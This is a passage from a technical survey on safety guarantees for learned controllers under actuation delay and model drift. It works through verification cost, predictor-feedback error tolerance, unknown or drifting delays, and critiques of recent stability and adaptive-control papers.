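In a system with two state variables and one input, an actuation delay of five steps adds five pending actions to the state, so the augmented state has seven dimensions instead of two. With 100 grid points per axis, the number of checks rises from 10⁴ to 10¹⁴. At a million checks per second, the first grid takes a hundredth of a second and the second takes about three years. Using ten points per action axis would reduce the total to 10⁹, but the wider spacing requires a larger Lipschitz margin, which a valid certificate may fail to meet.

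Bound propagation avoids some of this computation. The queue of pending actions shifts by one place at each step, and linear bounds represent that shift exactly. The verifier can also split the axis that most affects the bound without splitting unimportant ones. But in the scalar example, every pending action changes the predicted state by at least its own size, so all of these axes matter. If α,β-CROWN's verification time kept growing by a factor of 2.4 per dimension, five more dimensions would increase it from 740 seconds to about 16 hours, even for equations as simple as the ten cubic ones.

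A certificate with fewer arguments takes less computation to check. If the policy reads only the present state, a Razumikhin test can compare the next state with just the present state and the state five steps ago. This test covers four dimensions and needs 10⁸ checks, but no function passes it for the standard scalar example. Zhou and colleagues saved time by verifying one certificate for many identical vehicles.

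### What drift adds

A formal proof covers a particular set of models and holds only while the true dynamics stay in that set. Wei and colleagues include the model's error in the proof as a disturbance of size at most ε(x), and state that the guarantee is exactly as strong as this bound. In the scalar example, a model with a = 1.2 and ε(x) = 0.1·|x| covers every a from 1.1 to 1.3. The proof remains valid as a changes within that range, but no longer applies if a reaches 1.31.

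Verification time therefore matters. Suppose a is 1.2 when verification starts and drifts by up to 0.0005 per step, as in the earlier example. It can leave the range after 200 steps, or 20 seconds at ten steps per second. A proof that took as long as α,β-CROWN's on the two-machine system would expire at about the time it finished, and one that took as long as dReal's would expire long before it finished. Widening the range to between 1.0 and 1.4 doubles how long the proof lasts, but if actions are limited to ±1, it reduces the certified distance from 3.33 to 2.5.

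### A guarantee from a finite number of runs

In March 2026, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, proposed to avoid both the model and the check of every state. They call a system *mean square stable* if the expected squared distance from the target tends to zero from every start within some radius. Let c(s) be the squared distance of state s from the target, capped at c̄, and let L be a function that lies between α₁·c and α₂·c. The program records M independent runs of T steps each and averages

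L(next state) − L(present state) + α₃·c(present state)

over all of them. With b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)·c̄ and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)·c̄, the theorem has two conditions: the average must be at most −ε, and T must be at least (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)). The system is then supposed to be mean square stable with probability at least

1 − exp(−2M·((ε − 2·b₁·T^(γ−1))/b₂)²).

The term with T accounts for the limited length of the runs, and the factor M accounts for their limited number. For example, if the fraction were 0.1 before squaring, 230 runs would give a probability of about 99%.

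The theorem also makes three assumptions about the runs. Under the policy, the probability distribution of the state must converge to a single stationary distribution. It must converge fast enough that its distances from the stationary distribution, summed over T steps, never exceed 2·T^γ for some γ between 0 and 1. The starting states must cover a neighbourhood of the target.

However, no set of runs can satisfy both of the theorem's conditions. The changes in L along a run add up to the final L minus the initial one, because the intermediate values cancel. Since L is always between 0 and α₂·c̄, the average change cannot be lower than −α₂·c̄/T. An average of −ε or less therefore requires T to be at most α₂·c̄/ε. This also means that ε is smaller than b₁, so the other condition requires T to be at least b₁/ε, which is larger than α₂·c̄/ε.

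The third assumption also rules out ordinary convergence. If the state starts at random and halves at every step, it approaches zero but never reaches it. The stationary distribution has all its weight at zero, so its distance from the state's distribution stays at the maximum of 2. After T steps these distances add up to 2·T, which exceeds 2·T^γ once T is above 1.

Han and colleagues use the same average to train a policy. Their algorithm, L-REINFORCE, extends REINFORCE, a classic method that makes actions more likely if low costs tend to follow them. In each round, L-REINFORCE

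1. records M runs of T steps with the current policy,
2. scores each action by α₃ times the costs that follow it, plus L at the end of the run,
3. makes actions with low scores more likely,
4. trains the network inside L to predict future costs.

It stops when the average falls below −ε for some positive α₃. If L equals c and α₃ is 1, the update is essentially the REINFORCE update.

They tested both algorithms on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The policy could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, or apply no force. From several starting positions, the L-REINFORCE policy brought the cart to the target and kept the pole upright. With REINFORCE, the cart did not settle and the pole kept swinging. The plots show individual trajectories, not how often each method failed. The two algorithms also used different cost functions, so L may not explain the whole difference.

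The experiment does not support the stated probability either. It used 20 runs per round, each 250 steps long, but with its settings (b₁ at least 15 and ε = 0.0001) the theorem would require at least 150,000 steps. A plot of the stability probability shows values calculated from the formula, not measured success rates. The results are therefore modest evidence for L-REINFORCE as a training method.

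Even a corrected theorem would apply only to the system that produced the runs, because its probability calculation requires every run to follow the same dynamics. Suppose a changes from 1.2 to 1.4 in the scalar example with u = −0.3·x. The state shrinks by 10% per step before the change and grows by 10% per step after it. Over ten steps from x = 1, x² falls by 0.88 under the old dynamics and rises by 5.73 under the new ones. If 90 of 100 recorded runs are from before the change, x² still falls by 0.22 on average, so the data pass the test if α₃ and ε are small enough, even though the current system diverges. Adding more old runs would increase M and the stated confidence but provide no information about the new dynamics.

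## Delay and drift together

When actions take effect late, the controller has to choose each action for a state several steps ahead, so it must use its model to predict further into the future. If the system also drifts, the model becomes less accurate during those steps. A safety proof that covers both delay and drift has to account for how model error affects the prediction, and how the resulting prediction error affects the certificate and the filter.

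### The combined argument

Such a proof needs five premises.

1. The model's error bounds contain the true dynamics until the new action has taken effect. Iten and colleagues prove a bound for the current episode, given a limit on the drift between episodes. They say that their results can be extended to drift within an episode, but the bound they state assumes fixed dynamics there. Under delay, the engineer also has to assume a limit on the drift during the next d steps.

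2. The prediction error has a known limit. This follows from premise 1 if the controller knows the delay and its own past actions. If the model is wrong by at most ε per step and the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L, the error after d steps is at most ε·(1 + L + … + Lᵈ⁻¹). Iten and colleagues instead follow the model error through to the predicted return, which does not bound the error in the state.

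3. The certificate still holds with a prediction error of that size. Kiss and colleagues prove this for barrier functions with a large enough safety margin, but they take the limit on the effect of prediction errors as given.

4. The filter always has a permitted action. Kiss and colleagues give a condition for this, which the engineer has to check throughout the safe set. If the model is learned, the check must cover every system within the error bounds, and drift can make an earlier check invalid.

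5. A fallback controller keeps the system safe under the same delay when the filter has no solution or the model turns out to be wrong. The theorems behind the other premises do not supply one.

The theorems for premises 1 and 3 also cannot be combined directly. Iten and colleagues work in discrete time with Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, while Kiss and colleagues work in continuous time and allow only disturbances below a fixed bound. In a 2026 survey, Alves Neto writes that combining control theory's guarantees for delayed systems with learned controllers "remains largely unresolved".

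### How much model error a predictor tolerates

The scalar example shows how the first three premises depend on each other. Suppose the controller has an estimate â of a and uses it for predictor feedback:

p̂(t) = âᵈ·x(t) + âᵈ⁻¹·u(t−d) + … + u(t−1), with u(t) = −â·p̂(t).

Moving all the actions to one side gives

u(t) + â·u(t−1) + … + âᵈ·u(t−d) = −âᵈ⁺¹·x(t).

Without noise, the system equation also gives each action in terms of the states around it, since u(t−d) = x(t+1) − a(t)·x(t). Substituting this for all d + 1 actions cancels most of the terms and leaves

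x(t+1) = e(t)·x(t) + â·e(t−1)·x(t−1) + … + âᵈ·e(t−d)·x(t−d),

where e is the difference between the true a at each step and the estimate â. With an exact model, every e is zero and so is the next state. Otherwise, an error made i steps ago returns multiplied by âⁱ. The equation remains true if the controller updates its estimate at every step, provided that â is the value it used when it chose u(t−d).

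Let E be the largest size of e. The next state is then at most E·(1 + â + … + âᵈ) times the largest of the last d + 1 states. The loop is therefore stable if

E < 1 / (1 + â + … + âᵈ).

For â = 1.2, this allows an error of up to 1 without delay, but only 0.134 with a delay of four steps.

The sliding window in the earlier drift example gave a model error of 0.075. While an action waits to take effect, a can drift by another 0.0005 per step, so E is 0.075 + 0.0005·d. Noise of size up to W adds at most W·(1 + â + … + âᵈ) to the next state. When the test passes, the state therefore settles within a radius of

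W·(1 + â + … + âᵈ) / (1 − E·(1 + â + … + âᵈ)).

| Delay d | Error tolerated | Model error plus drift | Radius under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0750 | 1.1·W |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.0755 | 2.6·W |
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.0760 | 5.0·W |
| 3 | 0.186 | 0.0765 | 9.1·W |
| 4 | 0.134 | 0.0770 | 17.4·W |
| 5 | 0.101 | 0.0775 | 43.1·W |
| 6 | 0.0774 | 0.0780 | no guarantee |

A delay of five steps passes, but six fails. Even at five steps the guarantee is weak, because its radius is more than four times the 9.9·W that an exact model would give.

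The test may also pass only temporarily. If a keeps rising, â rises with it, and the tolerated error falls. At a delay of five steps, the test fails once â reaches about 1.304, roughly 210 steps after it was 1.2. The model error of 0.075 also includes only one standard deviation of statistical error. With two, the model error is 0.119, and the longest delay that passes is four steps.

### The link to Razumikhin's condition

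The stability test is a Razumikhin condition with V(x) = |x| and a window of d + 1 states. As shown earlier, no Razumikhin function with this window works for policies that depend only on the current state, because x grows by a fifth whenever the action taking effect is zero. The predictor policy avoids this problem once its own actions begin to take effect, because the queue then contains corrections computed from past states. The test therefore applies only from step d + 1. Before then, the queue starts empty and the state can grow by a factor of aᵈ.

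Failing the test does not prove that the loop is unstable. The test counts the full drift in every term, although the oldest term contains no drift and the newest contains all of it. A sharper test adds up the terms with their own errors:

Σ âⁱ·(0.075 + 0.0005·(d − i)), for i from 0 to d.

For d = 6 and â = 1.2, the sum is 0.983, which is below 1, so the loop is stable. At d = 7, the sum exceeds 1 even without drift, and a constant error of +0.075 makes the state diverge.

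The sign of the error also matters. With d = 1, the test tolerates errors up to 0.455. The loop is unstable with a constant error of +0.5 but stable with a constant error of −0.8, so when the error is constant, overestimating a is safer than underestimating it. If only the size of the error is known, the controller can't use this advantage, because the error could be constant and positive.

### Limited actions, the filter and the fallback

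The calculation so far allows actions of any size. If actions must lie between −1 and 1, the proof must also show that the predictor policy never exceeds these limits. For d = 4, if a stays within 0.077 of 1.2, the size of each state is at most 0.573 times the largest of the previous five. Every action equals the next state minus a times the current state, so if the previous five states lie within c of the target, the action's size is at most (0.573 + 1.277)·c. This is at most 1 if c is below 0.54. If the queue starts empty, the state can grow by a factor of 1.277⁴ ≈ 2.66 before the first action takes effect, so this proof covers only starting states within 0.20 of the target.

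That is far below 2.41, the largest deviation from which a controller could recover if a were known to be exactly 1.2. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because no controller can recover from a deviation beyond 1.36 if a is 1.277. The rest comes from the policy, which is designed to cancel the whole deviation in one action. A policy that clips its actions at ±1 might recover from more states, but it needs a different proof.

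Drift can also leave a filter without a solution. With no delay and a = 1.2, a filter with the barrier 5 − x can let the state get almost to 5, where the strongest correction is just enough to stop it from growing. If a then rises to 1.2005, the same correction takes the state from 5 to 5.0025, and the state keeps growing. The boundary therefore has to move inward ahead of the drift. If a rises by 0.0005 per step, the recoverable distance 1/(a − 1) shrinks by about 0.0125 per step. The controller must keep the state below about 4.94, where it can still move the state inward that fast.

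Once the filter fails, the fallback has to work without relying on a model that may be wrong. A simple policy u = −k·x needs no model, but it has to tolerate the delay. The policy u = −x, which was a safe starting policy in the delay-free example, fails to stabilize the scalar system at any delay of one step or more. With a delay of four steps, only gains between 0.2 and 0.267 stabilize the system for a = 1.2, and no gain does once a reaches 1.25, which takes 100 steps at the assumed drift rate. A fallback that predicts the future state can handle longer delays, but it depends on the model.

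A fallback also cannot cancel actions already sent. Molnar et al. and Kiss et al. assume that the initial queue of actions keeps the system safe until the first filtered action arrives. The same assumption must hold every time a fallback takes over. The controller therefore has to use the predicted state to decide whether to switch, and allow for the error in that prediction.

### Detecting a switch late

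The dwell-time calculation assumed that the controller changes its policy at the moment the system switches modes. Suppose instead that it detects the switch five steps late and that V grows by a factor of 1.44 per step until then. This is how fast x² grows in the scalar example without control. After five steps V is 6.2 times its old value. When the controller changes, the proof switches to a new Lyapunov function, which may be three times as large. The total factor is

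1.44⁵·3 ≈ 18.6.

If the new controller multiplies V by 0.8 at each step, recovery takes 14 more steps, because 0.8¹³·18.6 is above 1 and 0.8¹⁴·18.6 is below it. The mode therefore has to last at least 19 steps, compared with five if the controller had detected the switch immediately.

An actuation delay makes V grow for longer. With d = 4, the new controller's first action arrives four steps after the alarm, so V grows for nine steps. It reaches about 80 times its old value when the function changes, and recovery takes 20 steps after that. Each extra step of detection or actuation delay adds about 1.6 steps of recovery.

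The growth also limits where the system may be when the switch happens. To keep the state inside the level set V ≤ c, V must be at most c/18.6 at the switch without the delay, or about c/80 with it. If V is x², the state must be within 23% of the permitted distance from the origin without the delay, or 11% with it.

In Yang's walker experiment, the fastest alarm came after about 100 decisions. If V grew by a factor of 1.44 at each decision, it would reach nearly 7·10¹⁵ times its starting value. Detection that slow is useful only if the system remains stable or nearly stable under the old controller.

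### When the delay is unknown

An error in the delay can be worse than an error in a. Suppose the controller knows a = 1.2 exactly, assumes a delay of m steps and uses u = −1.2·p̂. If the true delay is d, the loop's solutions are built from terms zᵗ, where z satisfies

zᵈ⁺¹ − 1.2ᵐ⁺¹·zᵈ⁻ᵐ + 1.2ᵐ⁺¹ = 0.

If d is greater than m, the product of the roots has size 1.2ᵐ⁺¹, which is above 1, so at least one root also has size above 1. If d is smaller than m, multiplying the equation by zᵐ⁻ᵈ gives a polynomial with the same product. A one-step error in either direction therefore makes this loop unstable, however long the delay is.

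A policy with a lower gain tolerates larger errors in the assumed delay. With an assumed delay of one step and u = −0.3·p̂, the loop is stable for any constant true delay from zero to three steps. However, even when the assumed delay is correct, the predicted state shrinks by only 10% per step.

Another option is to estimate the delay during operation. Bhan, Krstic and Shi (2025), in *Stabilization of nonlinear systems with unknown delays via delay-adaptive neural operator approximate predictors*, prove stability for such a predictor. The delay is constant and lies in a known range, the equations of motion are known, and a given policy would stabilize the system without delay. The controller repeats these steps continually:

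1. It predicts the states over the estimated delay from the present state and the actions in transit.
2. It compares those actions with the ones its policy would choose at the predicted states.
3. It adjusts the delay estimate according to the differences, weighted by how strongly a change in the delay would affect the policy's actions.
4. It sends the action that the policy chooses at the end of the prediction.

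Dividing the adjustment by a quantity that grows with the state and the differences keeps the estimate from changing too quickly. The estimate also stays within the known range.

Most nonlinear systems have no formula for the predicted state, so Bhan and colleagues compute it with a *neural operator*, a neural network whose input and output can be whole functions, such as a history of actions. In their tests it was up to 15 times as fast as a standard iterative method. Earlier work proved that the state converges to the target with an exact predictor, but with an approximate one it converges only to a neighbourhood of the target. If the controller can measure the actions in transit, the guarantee covers a bounded set of starting conditions, and its bound grows with the network's error and the width of the range of possible delays. Otherwise, the guarantee is only local, and the initial estimate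 of the delay must be close to the true value.

Assuming that the actions in transit can be measured is strong, because a controller that can see which command is acting now could find it in its log and calculate the delay, as long as its commands vary. The local result is therefore more relevant to a truck with an unknown brake delay.

Bhan and colleagues also bound how much the prediction changes with the state, the actions and the delay estimate. The bound contains the factor exp(D·C), where D is the longest possible delay and C is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. It implies that a network can approximate the predictor as closely as desired, but it is too loose to serve as a safety margin. With D = 1, C = 1 and states and actions no larger than 1, the bound allows an error of 0.1 in the delay to change the prediction by up to 1.75.

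Simulations of a protein-regulation model and of micro-organisms growing in a tank confirmed stability with the approximate predictor. However, the theorem does not cover a learned or drifting model, because the proof treats the network's error as an error in solving known equations, and the controller uses the same equations to adjust the delay estimate.

For barrier functions, *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation* (2024) combines online estimates of the delay and disturbances with a delay bound that the controller updates as it runs. An earlier version of the method always protected against the worst case, which made the controller more cautious than necessary. A narrower bound lets the safety filter intervene less, but the filter is safe only while the true delay stays within the bound.

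### When the delay drifts

A brake whose response slows with wear has a drifting delay. One extra step of delay can disrupt control even when the controller predicted the state correctly. In the earlier example with d = 4 and a start at x = 1, the controller sent −2.49, which brought the state from 2.07 to zero. If the delay increases to five steps just after that action arrives, the system applies the same action again, which takes the state from zero to −2.49. If the delay decreases by a step, the system skips an action.

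For commands sent over a network, the engineer can avoid this by holding early commands at the actuator until they reach a fixed age. The total delay is then constant, as it was for the conservative agent's observations. However, holding every command for five steps instead of four reduces the tolerated model error in the scalar example from 0.134 to 0.101. This method also cannot remove a delay that arises inside the brake after the command arrives.

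### When a delay looks like changed dynamics

The controller can't correct its model properly without identifying whether the delay or the dynamics changed, and the data may fit both explanations. Suppose a truck driver requests a deceleration of 2 m/s², and one second later the truck has slowed by only 1 m/s. The brakes may have responded half a second late at full strength, or immediately at half strength. After two seconds, the truck has slowed by 3 m/s in the first case and 2 m/s in the second, so the two can be distinguished.

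Under feedback, the confusion can last indefinitely. In the scalar example, suppose the policy is u = −0.3·x and the recorded states shrink by exactly 10% per step. Each recorded action is then a fixed multiple of every other recent action, so a model can attribute the correction to any of them. Without delay, the data imply a = 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. With a delay of d steps, they imply a = 0.9 + 0.3/0.9ᵈ. The table shows three combinations of d and a that fit the data perfectly, with the distance from which the controller could recover in each case if actions were limited to ±1 and the queue were empty.

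| Delay d | Value of a | Recoverable distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1.233 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 1.270 | 2.29 |

A learner that assumes no delay would certify a distance of 5 when the true limit may be less than half that. More data of the same kind would only make it more confident. Discarding old data would not help either, because the new data are just as ambiguous.

A small deliberate change to one action can distinguish between the explanations. If the controller adds 0.5 to a single action, the effect appears in the next state without delay, and one or two steps later with delay. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a change of 0.5 is easy to see. Until it has made such a test, the controller should take only actions that are safe under all the explanations, which limits it to a distance of 2.29. The test action must also meet this condition.

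### A nearby test with hidden friction

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, studied a system in which past motion affects the present and the load changes. They simulated a robot arm with two joints and friction that depends on a hidden state z:

dz/dt = −z/τ + λ·(joint speed).

The constant τ sets how long past motion affects the friction, and the tests used values of 1, 2 and 5 seconds. Each episode began with a new payload between 0 and 1.5 kg. Joint measurements do not reveal z, so the measured state is not Markov. Cirrincione and Fagiolini argue that any policy that uses only the current measurements has an excess cost at least proportional to the remaining uncertainty about z.

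Their learned policy reads a short history of motion and a noisy estimate of the payload, then sets the gains of a conventional controller rather than choosing the motor torques directly. It uses a single layer of *self-attention*, a network component that learns which parts of the history to weight most. A second policy uses a standard Transformer, a deeper network also built on attention. The table gives the average reduction in tracking error compared with a controller with fixed gains.

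| Friction memory | Runs per policy | Single attention layer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 | 51% | 39% |
| 2 s | 5 | 55% | 36% |
| 5 s | 10 | 32% | 29% |

The new policy did better by 12 percentage points at 1 second and 19 at 2 seconds. At 5 seconds there was no significant difference. Cirrincione and Fagiolini report that four of the new policy's ten training runs failed at 5 seconds, but they describe only three of the failures. Two runs diverged, and one settled on a policy that ignored the payload. The Transformer failed in one run of ten. Cirrincione and Fagiolini suggest that the single layer gives information about the payload only one path to the output, so the policy cannot recover if training blocks that path.

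The results are good evidence that the smaller network can tune gains well, but weaker evidence that it does so by reconstructing the hidden friction. According to the theory, the history should cover the whole friction memory, or 100, 200 and 500 measurements in the three cases. The single-layer policy used only 20, 50 and 20, and the Transformer used 20 in every case. The fixed-gain controller also had the same tracking error at all three memory lengths, which suggests that this memory had little effect on the task. The main comparison does not include a learned policy without a history, which could settle the question.

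The safety part has a similar gap. The method learns a Lyapunov function V and replaces any gains that would not make V decrease fast enough. Its stability theorem assumes that suitable gains always exist and that the controller can calculate how fast V changes. But that rate depends on the hidden friction and the true payload, which the controller does not measure exactly. A proof would need bounds on both, as in premise 1 of the combined argument.

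The test also leaves out the hardest parts of delay and drift, because motor commands take effect at once and the payload stays fixed within each episode. Cirrincione and Fagiolini note that wear, temperature or lubrication could change the friction memory over time, but they keep it constant in each training run.
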